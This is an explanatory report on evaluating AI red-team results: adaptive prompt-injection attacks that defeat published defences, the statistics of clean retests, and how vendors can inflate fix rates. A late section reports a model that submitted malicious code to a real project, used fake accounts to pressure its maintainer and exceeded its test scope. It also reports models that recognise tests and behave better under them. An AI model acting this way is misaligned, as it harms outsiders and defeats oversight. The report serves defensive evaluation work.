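*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence for paying for the fresh campaign. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but they had used fixed lists of known attacks or automated attacks that weren't designed to beat the defence.

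Nasr and colleagues attacked each defence by repeatedly proposing attacks, scoring the results and revising the most promising attacks. Depending on the defence, they used a search program, a model trained by trial and error, or mathematical optimisation. They checked successful attacks by hand and also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Two that changed the prompt had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but let through over 95% of the new attacks. The attack success rate against a model retrained to resist prompt injection rose from 2% to 96%. Three of four filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. Another defence relied on a hidden check. Attackers who knew nothing about the check succeeded 76% of the time, while those who knew exactly how it worked succeeded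 95% of the time. This difference is a good reason to tell retesters what the fix is.

These attackers had plenty of computing power, and against the filters they could see how confident the filter was in each judgement. A customer filing tickets has neither advantage, so a real shop would probably see fewer successes per ticket than these rates imply. But the original tests had suggested that the defences hardly failed at all.

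In most tests published in 2026, adaptive attacks also succeeded more often than fixed ones, though the gap varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the two kinds of attack on several defences for two small open models. On one model, the highest success rate against each defence averaged 21.7% under fixed attacks and 41.8% under adaptive ones. On the other, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. These gaps show a serious weakness, but they are much smaller than a jump from 2% to 96%.

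The length of the campaign also matters. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) gave a model three secrets to protect and attacked it in rounds of ten attempts, revising the attacks after each round. After 25 rounds, no defended version had revealed all three secrets. When they continued, all five single defences that relied on a model broke, the first at round 39 and the last at round 277, so a vendor that stopped after 250 attempts would have missed all five failures. The break usually came suddenly, after many rounds with little or no leakage.

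The attacker's skill can matter just as much. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used teams of AI agents to attack Google's Gemini 4 Argon in 100 scenarios. When three weaker Gemini models attacked, with up to 150 tries per scenario, Argon resisted in all 100. When Argon attacked itself, it resisted in 87, and in only 66 with the full budget of 320 tries. By contrast, reused human-written attacks from a public competition work less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models. These figures aren't failure rates for a product, because the 100 scenarios had harmless goals and the researchers had switched off the defences that Google runs outside the model. They do show that results for the same unchanged system can range from perfect to poor depending on who tests it.

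A failed attack may also mean that the attack itself wasn't working. *RAISED*, a 2026 paper on training agents to resist prompt injection, tried an automated adaptive attack, but against most set-ups the tool never had a success to learn from. The paper leaves these runs out of its robustness results because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". A vendor can guard against mistaking a failed attack for a successful fix by having its retesters attack the old release too. If they can't break the version with the known weakness, their failure against the new one is weak evidence that the fix works.

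### Defences that held

The defences that have survived adaptive attacks tend to be those enforced by fixed code. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a system that checks each action an agent tries to take against a set of rules. Across three simulated workplaces, it cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written to get around Progent had a success rate of 2.6%.

This is encouraging, but the test was small. It used one weak model and one hand-written adaptive attack, which Narisetty and colleagues concede may have been poor. In one of the three workplaces, no attack succeeded even without Progent, so the results there provide no evidence about the defence. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed while under attack from 45% to 27%, and required about 15 times as many calls to the model. The researchers work for a company that builds security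 tools of this kind.

Deep and colleagues report an even cleaner result. They added ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the model's confidential instructions, and nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. But they counted a leak only when a secret or a run of words from the instructions appeared in the reply, which is almost exactly what the code blocks. A reply that gave away a secret in altered form would have passed the filter and been scored as safe. The result is good evidence that the code works as written, but weaker evidence that the secrets are safe. Several of the authors work for Swept AI, which sells tools for verifying such defences.

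### Why finding B is only reduced

On 8 and 9 April the testers replay the first campaign against release 3.3, running each of the same 40 templates ten times. None of the 400 tickets leads to a refund the shop doesn't owe, compared with 24 in March. The vendor would like to record both findings as removed.

From 13 to 24 April, two testers who are new to the product run another campaign. They write 20 new templates with the filter in mind and file each one ten times, using the same attacker, settings and scoring rule. Three of the 200 tickets succeed. One template produces a double refund in two of its ten runs, and another produces a late refund in one.

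The replay supports the claim that the filter helps, because successes fell from 24 to none in a like-for-like comparison. The result of 0 in 400 is less impressive than it sounds, since 350 of the tickets came from templates that had never worked, and only 20 concerned finding B. Any estimate of the true success rate based on this result applies only to the 40 templates used in the replay.

The vendor can't record either finding as "removed", because the agent still paid in the fresh campaign. If the better of the two new templates works one time in five, an attacker who files it ten times has an 89% chance of at least one double refund. The vendor also shouldn't claim that the attack success rate has fallen from 6% to 1.5% (3 in 200), because the testers wrote the new templates to beat the filter.

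The head of security therefore records findings A and B as "reduced" and cites both retests in the entries. Finding B can move to "removed" once the refund tool rejects second refunds and a reviewer has inspected the code. Finding A will probably stay "reduced", even if staff approve late refunds, because staff can make mistakes.

### How much gets fixed

Public data on fixes for AI systems come mostly from companies that sell testing. Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, a 2026 press release from a penetration-testing firm, states that customers had fixed 38% of the high-risk findings in their AI applications, the lowest share for any type of application. Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* gives a figure of 77.3% for APIs, the interfaces programs use to exchange data. The AI figure was 21% in Cobalt's previous edition, according to BetaNews' *Organizations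 fix under half of exploitable vulnerabilities* (2025). Cobalt's chief technology officer attributes the low rate largely to faults inside the models, which customers often can't repair themselves. Cobalt also recommends more frequent testing, in which it has a commercial interest.

Anthropic's ledger gives a more detailed count, but it covers flaws that AI has found in open-source software, often maintained by volunteers, rather than flaws in AI products. On 2 November 2026 it had 7,349 entries. Poireault, drawing on an analysis by the security firm VulnCheck, reports that 217 were marked fixed and 4,866 had been sent to maintainers but had no recorded fix. Anthropic had yet to report another 193, while 1,654 were duplicates and 419 had been withdrawn.

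The fix rate depends heavily on which fixes and findings are counted. Poireault divides the 217 fixes by all 37,966 candidates that Anthropic's models had produced, most of them unreviewed, and gets a rate below 1%. Leaving out duplicates and withdrawn entries gives 217 of 5,276, or 4%. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 patched flaws among 5,087 reported, or 12%. Cornelißen explains that the higher count includes every flaw for which maintainers have since released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report, while VulnCheck counted only entries with the status "fixed". Cornelißen adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its harsh tone.

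All these rates probably understate how much will eventually be fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows that 4,613 of the entries had appeared since 8 September, so their maintainers had had less than two months to fix them. But the number marked fixed rose by only 15 over the same period, which suggests maintainers can't keep up or Anthropic is slow to update the statuses. Cornelißen runs a much smaller project that checks every finding before reporting it, and says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 reports.

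### How the figures can flatter

A vendor can raise its closure rate by counting every closed finding as a success, however it was closed. Suppose it had ten findings and has removed four, reduced two, accepted two, disputed one and left one open. It can truthfully advertise that it has closed 90% of them, although it has removed only 40%. It could also split one easy finding into several, or downgrade a difficult one to low severity and report the rate for serious findings only.

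A reported fix rate also depends on how it is averaged. Cobalt's press release states that the typical organisation resolves 86% of its high-risk findings, but that only 52% of all such findings are fixed within five years, probably because a minority of organisations have very large backlogs. A testing firm could quote the first figure to reassure its customers or the second to alarm them.

Some fixes may not have resulted from the findings they appear to close. In an earlier look at Anthropic's ledger, VulnCheck noticed several patches that seemed to predate the report to the maintainer. A vendor can avoid this doubt in a red-team record by linking each finding to a specific change and its date.

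Time-to-fix figures usually leave out findings that are still open. A vendor that fixes its four easiest findings in five days and leaves the other six open has a median of five days. If it fixes those six after 200 days, the median rises to 200, even though its customers are now safer. Something similar may have happened among Cobalt's customers, whose median time to fix a high-risk AI finding rose from 19 days in 2025 to 36 in 2026 while the share they fixed also rose. Cobalt attributes the slower fixes to customers having moved on to harder problems. A half-life, the time it takes to fix half of all findings, is harder to distort because it includes open findings. Cobalt puts it at 10 days for the best organisations and 249 for the slowest.

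The time taken to deal with a finding also depends on which dates are used. The vendor of the support agent dealt with finding B in 25 days, inside its 30-day deadline, counting from the report to release 3.3. Counting to the end of the fresh campaign gives 42 days, or 51 if the count starts when the testers first saw a double refund. Such choices may partly explain why, in Cobalt's survey of 450 security professionals, 57% of executives said their organisation consistently met its deadlines for fixes, but only 15% of the people doing the work agreed. A buyer can avoid most of this ambiguity by asking for a list of every finding, including open ones, with its severity, its closing state and the dates on which the testers found it, the vendor changed something and a retest ended.

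## What a clean retest establishes

When testers replayed the first campaign against release 3.3, none of their 400 tickets succeeded. The observed attack success rate is 0%, but the true rate may be higher. An attack that works on average once in a thousand tries has about a two-in-three chance of failing all 400 times.

### The bound after zero successes

Suppose each ticket succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. A single ticket fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* tickets fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians conventionally rule out any value of *p* that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest value they can't rule out solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives

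*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* the bound is close to 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the "rule of three". Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the rule to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in a medical journal. For the replay, both the formula and the shortcut give about 0.75%.

At a rate of 0.75% per ticket, someone who files 100 tickets has a 53% chance of getting at least one refund (1 − 0.9925¹⁰⁰).

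The bound means that if the rate were above 0.75%, fewer than one replay in twenty would come out clean. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.75%, and it is not an estimate of the rate, which could be far lower.

Only 20 of the 400 tickets used the two templates behind the double refunds in finding B, so zero successes gives a much looser bound there, about 14%. The replay is still good evidence that the filter affects those templates. In March, one template worked in three of its ten runs and the other in one of ten. At those rates, all 20 tickets would fail only about 1% of the time.

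### How far a buyer should change its mind

A shop deciding whether to buy the agent wants to know how much more confident the clean replay should make it. Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, answers this by comparing two hypotheses. Under one, the agent fails at an unacceptable rate *p*ᵤ, and under the other at a lower, acceptable rate *p*ₛ. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its probability under the unacceptable rate divided by its probability under the acceptable one:

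Λ₀ = [(1 − *p*ᵤ)/(1 − *p*ₛ)]^*n*.

The shop multiplies its earlier odds that the agent is unacceptable by this ratio. A ratio near 1 barely changes those odds, while a ratio near 0 greatly lowers them.

Suppose the shop could tolerate a rate of 0.5% but not 1%. For 400 clean tickets the ratio is 0.13, so a shop that began at 50% should lower its probability that the agent is unacceptable to about 12%. If the shop could tolerate 0.05% but not 0.1%, the ratio is 0.82 and the probability falls only to 45%. Clean results become less informative as failures become rarer, because even an unacceptable agent would probably pass.

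The evidence a buyer needs depends on the stakes. Let *L* be the cost of deploying an unacceptable agent divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay. Kaur shows that a buyer who wants to minimise expected cost should deploy once the odds that the agent is unacceptable fall to 1/*L*. The clean result must therefore have a likelihood ratio of at most τ = 1/(*L* × prior odds). If deploying an unacceptable agent would cost the shop ten times as much as an unnecessary delay, and the shop begins with even odds, it needs a ratio of at most 0.1. If it begins with odds of four to one that the agent is unacceptable, it needs at most 0.025.

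Kaur uses these thresholds to tabulate how many clean, independent trials each claim needs when the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one.

| Claim | Unacceptable rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is below a stated upper bound | Any number | Any number | Any number | Any number |
| Odds of an unacceptable system fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
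| A system with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

At a rate of 1%, the replay's 400 tickets are enough to halve the odds and to keep the chance of wrongly passing the agent below 5%, but just short of enough to cut the odds tenfold. At 0.1%, the tickets support only the upper bound.

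Kaur compared eight widely used test suites, containing 250 to 2,100 prompts, with these requirements. Seven were large enough to keep the chance of a wrong pass below 5% if the failure rate was 1%, but none were large enough if it was 0.1%. The comparison is rough because Kaur assumed the failure rates and two of the suites do not measure resistance to attack.

A vendor needs a much larger test to show that its failure rate has halved. According to Kaur, detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability takes about 3,679 prompts for each version. A test can therefore be large enough to put an upper bound on one release's failure rate but too small to show that the release is better than the last.

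### Failures too rare for a benchmark

Since the required number of trials grows as failures become rarer, any limit on testing also limits what a clean result can establish. If a tester can afford at most *N* independent trials, and the acceptable rate is a fraction *r* of the unacceptable one, Kaur puts the lowest rate at which a clean result can meet the threshold τ at approximately

*p*ₘᵢₙ = −ln τ / [*N*(1 − *r*)].

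With 100,000 trials and an acceptable rate half the unacceptable one, a clean result can halve the odds that the system fails at the unacceptable rate only if that rate is above about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. If the support agent's vendor could run at most 10,000 tickets and wanted to cut the odds tenfold, the unacceptable rate would have to be above about one in 2,200. For lower rates, the vendor needs another kind of evidence, such as a reviewer's inspection of the code that blocks second refunds.

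The formula holds for a fixed scoring rule, but testers can sometimes choose a more sensitive rule, such as counting improper refund attempts even when the tool blocks them. Attempts are more common than completed refunds, so testers need fewer tickets to bound their rate. But that bound covers only attempts, and the vendor would still have to show how many of them the tool blocks. Relabelling or averaging the same results afterwards adds no evidence.

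Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and mostly decades old. The limit assumes that trials are roughly independent and that the number of trials constrains the tester. Kaur leaves open whether adaptive attackers, who learn from each attempt, could find rare failures more efficiently.

### When a clean sheet outweighs one failure

Kaur shows that, when the question is how often a system fails, enough failed attacks can count for at least as much as one successful attack. The table gives the factor by which each result should multiply a buyer's odds, using Kaur's formulas for a benchmark of 520 prompts and again setting the acceptable failure rate at half the unacceptable one.

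| Unacceptable rate | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 towards acceptable | 6.8 towards acceptable |
| 0.5% | 3.7 towards acceptable | 1.8 towards acceptable |
| 0.2% | 1.7 towards acceptable | 1.2 towards unacceptable |
| 0.1% | 1.3 towards acceptable | 1.5 towards unacceptable |
| 0.01% | 1.03 towards acceptable | 1.95 towards unacceptable |

A clean result is the stronger evidence at any rate above about 0.13%. This threshold is approximately ln(1/*r*) / [2*n*(1 − *r*)] for a benchmark of *n* prompts, so it falls as the benchmark grows.

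If the feared failure rate is 1%, a tester should expect about five failures in 520 prompts, so a single failure suggests that the system is better than feared. Both results then favour the acceptable hypothesis, and the clean one favours it more. A clean result outweighs a failure that points the other way only when the feared rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

A single reproducible failure also proves that the agent can fail in that way, which is a separate question from how often it does. No clean result can rule out that possibility. Kaur warns against comparing the two kinds of evidence as if they addressed the same question, because the failure would then look like much stronger evidence about failure rates than it is.

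### Ten runs of one template

The bound of 0.75% treats all 400 tickets as independent, although runs of the same template tend to resemble each other.

Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ, which is 1 if runs of the same template always give the same result and 0 if they are no more alike than runs of different templates. With *m* runs per template, the usual correction divides the number of trials by the "design effect", 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With ten runs per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 400 tickets carry roughly as much information as 210 independent ones. Using 210 in the formula raises the bound from 0.75% to about 1.4%. The replay should then cut the odds of a 1% rate by a factor of about 3, instead of 7.5.

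Kaur calls this substitution a heuristic. The design effect describes how clustering increases the variance of an average, and 210 is not a real count of independent trials. Kaur instead recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own success rate drawn from a common distribution. With the same correlation of 0.1, that model gives a bound of about 1.1%.

The vendor can't estimate the correlation from the replay, because a run with no successes doesn't show how successes cluster. In March, all 24 successes came from five of the 40 templates, which implies a correlation of about 0.6. If that also held for release 3.3, the 400 tickets would provide only as much information as about 63 independent ones, and the rough bound would be about 4.7%. The filter may have changed how successes cluster, so this isn't a better estimate than 1.4%, but the difference shows how much the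 bound depends on the correlation, which vendors rarely report.

Kaur found a similar problem in the model card that Anthropic published for Claude 2 in 2023. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, or 1,640 in all, and reported that four prompts produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. Readers can therefore calculate the share of prompts with a bad response (4 in 328), but not the share of responses that were bad, which is closer to what users experience.

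### Why three successes in 200 don't contradict the bound

In the fresh campaign later in April, three of 200 tickets succeeded, a rate of 1.5%. That is twice the bound of 0.75% and slightly above the rough bound of 1.4%, although the testers attacked the same release. The results are compatible because the bounds from the replay apply only to the 40 March templates, while the fresh campaign used new templates designed to get past the filter.

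A bound on the success rate of one set of attacks doesn't apply to another set unless there is some reason to think the two behave alike. In the extreme case, the test could omit a kind of ticket that always succeeds and makes up most of what real attackers send. Ordinary sampling has the same limitation, since a survey of people in Dublin can't by itself establish what people in Cork think.

Kaur measured how similar two public benchmarks of harmful requests are to 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 against each other and less than 0.06 against the real queries, with higher scores meaning more similar. The real queries came mostly from ordinary users, as Kaur notes, so the benchmarks may still resemble what attackers send. Nobody seems to have published a large collection of real attacks that could settle this.

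Pooling the two retests would give 3 successes in 600 tickets, or 0.5%, but adding another 400 replayed tickets with no further successes would lower the rate to 0.3%. The vendor should therefore report the two results separately.

### Showing that the tester could have succeeded

A clean retest is reassuring only if the test procedure has been shown to find weaknesses that are present. Laboratories check this with a positive control. For a red team, that means running the same procedure against a system with a weakness that the testers planted or already know about, and recording how often they find it. Letting retesters attack the old release as well, as advised, is a simple version of this check.

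In Kaur's framework, the control supplies *q*₁, the probability that the procedure succeeds against an unacceptable system. The buyer also needs *q*₀, the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. Each independent clean repetition then has a likelihood ratio of (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀).

Suppose a campaign breaks 90% of unacceptable agents and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the ratio is 0.1/0.9, so the odds that the agent is unacceptable fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to lower the odds as much if unacceptable systems failed on one prompt in a thousand. But if the campaign breaks 90% of both kinds of agent, the ratio is 1 and a clean result doesn't help tell them apart. A high attack success rate elsewhere is therefore a poor guide to a red team's usefulness. Kaur chose these rates as illustrations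 and did not measure them.

For the support agent, the vendor could prepare several copies with different weaknesses, mix them with copies it considers sound and not tell the testers which is which. This takes time, and a handful of copies leaves *q*₁ uncertain. If the testers find the weaknesses in all five flawed copies, applying the zero-success formula to their misses shows that they could still be missing up to 45% of such weaknesses.

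Planted weaknesses may also be easier to find than natural ones. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested how well language models find security flaws in files with a known number of them. In C programs, Llama 3.3 70B found 94% of the flaws when each file had one, but only 46% when each had nine. Other models showed a similar drop, apparently because they stopped looking after finding a few. Newer models may do better, but a tester's results on a copy with one planted weakness may not predict how it will do on a product with many.

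### Why an adaptive campaign counts as one trial

The fresh campaign's testers spent part of their time exploring, changing each ticket based on the agent's answer to the last one. The formula requires trials that are independent and equally likely to succeed, but each of these tickets depends on the ones before it, and its chance of success should rise as the testers learn. Even if they had sent 300 tickets this way without success, it would be wrong to use the formula to report a bound of 1%.

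Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial requires a different team, or the same procedure from a new starting point, and must not use what the earlier attackers learned. Kaur considers counting each attempt as a separate trial the most likely way to misuse the framework in the evaluator's favour.

Such a count can mislead badly. In the secret-keeping experiment by Deep and colleagues, the formula would have put the success rate below 1.2% after the first 250 adaptive attempts, but five of the defences later broke.

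With one clean campaign, the formula gives a bound of 95%, which is practically useless. Bringing the bound below 10% would take 29 clean campaigns, and few vendors would pay for more than two or three. Most of the value of expensive adaptive campaigns as evidence therefore depends on positive controls. If the vendor can show that its testers break 90% of unacceptable agents and only 10% of acceptable ones, two clean campaigns cut the odds that the agent is unacceptable by a factor of 81.

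Testers can count each ticket in a replay of fixed templates, after correcting for clustering, because nobody changes a ticket in response to an earlier answer.

### What to report with a clean result

Kaur proposes a 22-field template for reporting a clean result, to be completed for each kind of harm. The table shows a condensed version, filled in for the April replay.

| Field | Entry for the replay |
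|---|---|
| Harm and threat model | A refund the shop doesn't owe; a member of the public who files tickets |
| Procedure | Fixed replay of the 40 March templates |
| Trial unit | One ticket in a fresh conversation |
| Trials and successes | 400 and 0 |
| Runs per template | 10 |
| Correlation between runs | 0.1, assumed |
| Effective sample size | About 210 |
| Exact upper bound, ignoring clustering | 0.75% |
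| Upper bound from a model of the clustering | 1.1% |
| Smallest effect the test should detect, and its power | Not set before the test |
| Evidence threshold | Ratio of 0.1, from a loss ratio of 10 and even prior odds |
| Success rates against unacceptable and acceptable systems | 1% and 0.5%, assumed |
| Evidence per ticket | 0.007 bits (one bit halves the odds) |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.13 if all tickets are independent; about 0.35 after the rough correction for clustering |
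| Strongest claim supported | Odds of a 1% rate fall by a factor of 2 |
| Similarity to real tickets | Not measured |
| Consistency across rewordings | Not measured |
| Results on new kinds of attack | 3 in 200 |
| Rates too low to test | Below about one in 2,200, if 10,000 tickets are affordable |

The missing entries are also useful to a buyer. A vendor that chose the smallest effect after testing would be fitting it to the result, so Kaur wants evaluators to set the target rates and decision rules beforehand. Many of the other fields need only data the vendor already has. Yet in a preliminary review of nine public reports on leading AI models, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials, and no report with enough detail to correct for clustering.

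### Estimating weaknesses nobody found

Software testers had to work out what a clean result meant before red teams did. In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme (2018) describes meeting a company whose main product was a fuzzer, a program that feeds another program huge numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. Assessors used the fuzzer when certifying medical devices. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much risk could remain, so individual security researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

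Böhme suggests borrowing a method from ecology. Biologists who sample insects in a rainforest can't catch every species, but they can use the rare ones in their sample to estimate how many they missed. If many species turned up only once, there are probably many more to find. Böhme treats each distinct behaviour of a program as a species and each test input as a captured insect.

The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input will reveal a new behaviour is *f*₁/*n*, where *f*₁ is the number of behaviours seen exactly once and *n* is the number of inputs tested. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) shows that if no error has appeared, this estimate is an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one. Another formula estimates the number of behaviours still unseen as *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), where *f*₂ is the number seen exactly twice.

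Suppose the vendor generates 2,000 random tickets and groups the agent's actions into patterns, such as checking an order and then refusing a refund. It finds 60 patterns, eight of which appear once and four twice. The chance that the next ticket produces a new pattern is about 8/2,000, or 0.4%, and about eight patterns remain unseen (8²/(2 × 4)).

Critics have long objected that software is discontinuous. An engineer can load a bridge at a few points and predict how the rest will behave, but changing one character can send a program down a completely different path. Böhme replies that the ecological methods don't assume continuity, and that typical programs don't resemble the artificial examples built to make extrapolation fail.

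The risk estimates cover only failures that the testers' tool can generate and their checks can recognise, so tests with random text tickets don't measure the risk from malicious attachments. The estimates also assume that the tool doesn't adapt its inputs to earlier results, and Böhme leaves the correction for adaptive tools to future research. They understate the risk from an attacker who has more resources or a better tool than the assessor.

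When two teams test the same system, the vendor can use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many weaknesses both missed. This method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology. Suppose a London team finds 12 weaknesses in the support agent and a Dublin team finds 10, with six in common. The Dublin team found half of the London team's weaknesses. If it also found half of all weaknesses, there are about 20. The teams found 16 between them, so about four remain undiscovered.

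Statisticians often use Chapman's version, which corrects for small numbers. With *n*₁ and *n*₂ findings and *m* in common, the estimated total is

(*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1.

Here it gives 13 × 11/7 − 1, or 19.4, so about three weaknesses remain undiscovered. If the teams had shared only three findings, the estimate would rise to about 35, of which they would have found 19.

Both versions assume that the teams test the same unchanged system and work independently, that someone matches their findings correctly, and that no weakness is much easier to find than the others. Red teams easily violate the independence assumption. If the London and Dublin teams use the same attack tool, they will find the same easy weaknesses and miss the same hard ones. With nine findings in common, the estimate would be 13.3 weaknesses and the teams would have found 13 between them, so the product would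 look almost fully explored.

Matching the two teams' findings takes judgement, because one team may report as a single weakness what the other splits into three. Some weaknesses are also harder to find than others, which makes the estimate too low. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a security vendor's benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 found all the hard-coded passwords in the reference set but none of the insecure connections. The reference set came from Snyk's own scanner, so these figures measure agreement with that product. Still, two teams relying on the same model would probably miss the same weaknesses.

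According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), Eick and colleagues applied capture-recapture to 13 reviews of software requirements and designs, treating the defects each inspector found as a capture. They didn't know the true number of defects, so they couldn't check whether their estimates were right.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used the method to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions were missing from incomplete logs, then checked the estimates against the true count. With two logs that lost records in the same outages, the 95% interval contained the true count in only 10 of 277 runs. Adding a different kind of evidence, a record of what the agent had changed by the end, raised this to 269 of 277, after Theodoro excluded 23 runs for technical faults. In simulations, poor matching and uneven losses also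 ruined the estimates, and nothing in the output showed this. Red teams with similar methods can likewise miss the same weaknesses, although undiscovered weaknesses are not the same as missing log entries. A vendor should choose teams with different methods and explain how they differ.

There is little evidence on how well the method works for AI red teaming. Theodoro mentions a 2026 preprint by Hirashima that uses it to estimate how complete a language model's security audit of a web application is, treating each angle of the audit as a capture, but there the AI is the tester, not the product under attack. Theodoro also cites a project on labelling errors where the method gave valid intervals, but they were too wide to be more useful than a simple count.

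### Models that recognise tests

Even a large test by independent teams is a poor guide if the model behaves better when tested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* says Anthropic reported that, in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* says this awareness is growing from one Claude model to the next. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

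The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has published the most detailed recent evidence. In July 2026, it tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a practice network, with internet access deliberately left on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model did no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

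In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how often eight models would attack outsiders. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Claude Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 did not try this in any run.

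These two clean results may mean different things. When Opus 5.5 held back, it mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack where the obstacles were smaller. Newer Anthropic models, including Opus 5.5, were also much more likely to suspect a test of their behaviour than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the newer models' improvement comes from better training and how much from recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on this.

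Test awareness can also make a model look worse. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked more freely than it would in reality. But Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model thinks its surroundings are simulated. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described its real targets as simulated, often for reasons that didn't support that conclusion.

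Asking a model how it would behave is no substitute for testing it. In replays of the July incident, the researchers added more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the test. When asked directly, Mythos 5 increasingly agreed that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked just as often. It attacked in three of 25 runs even after the researchers added a section telling it not to.

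Test recognition can greatly weaken the evidence from a clean retest. Suppose the support agent recognises 80% of the replay's tickets as tests and handles those perfectly, but treats the rest as it would real ones. Only 80 of the 400 tickets are then evidence about live use, and the bound rises from 0.75% to 3.7%, before any correction for clustering. If the agent recognises every ticket, filing more doesn't help. Kaur points out that a positive control can also mislead if the flawed copy doesn't recognise the test but the real product does.

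Järviniemi and colleagues studied models that chose to attack outsiders during hacking challenges, and they don't claim that their results extend to other settings. The support agent has a different problem, which is that customers can deceive it, but it might still be more careful with a ticket from an invented customer with no order history. The vendor can reduce this risk by making its test data realistic. It can also check for the problem by searching the model's reasoning for mentions of tests and by asking the model afterwards what it thought was happening. AISI used both checks, though its researchers caution that they depend on the model's own words, which nobody knows how to verify. With a shop's consent, the vendor could also place test tickets in the live queue, hold any payments, and compare the success rate with that in the test copy.

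## Stating residual risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all controls and fixes are in place, and a list of open findings describes only part of it. By the end of April, the head of security at the support agent's vendor has recorded findings A and B as reduced, and a summary for customers could truthfully read "two findings, both addressed, none open". Yet three of the last 200 test tickets got a refund the shop didn't owe, nobody has tested attachments, and the refund tool still doesn't check whether an order already has a refund.

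### The four parts

A full statement of residual risk covers known weaknesses that the vendor has left open, weaknesses it has reduced but not removed, areas nobody tested, and an allowance for weaknesses that testing missed.

Open weaknesses are the easiest residual risk to report because the list of findings already contains them, and many reports cover no other kind. The findings for the support agent include no open weaknesses.

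A report that sorts findings only into "open" and "closed" can easily omit weaknesses that a fix reduced but didn't eliminate. The residual risk statement should give the latest success rate from testers who were trying to beat the fix, which here is 3 in 200. It should also say that the March templates all failed when replayed, but that result can't replace the testers' success rate.

The residual risk statement has to list the untested areas, such as attachments and staff accounts, even though the test record already lists them as exclusions. This is because vendors often send customers a summary instead of the whole record.

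Test results can supply part of the allowance for what no test found. Two of the 20 templates in the April campaign worked, so perhaps one in ten similar new templates would work, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 32%. This estimate covers only ticket text by writers of similar skill. A stronger attacker may find much more. OpenAI assumed this when its latest models had "saturated" the common robustness tests, scoring too high for the tests to measure progress. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes the automated attacker that the company trained in response.

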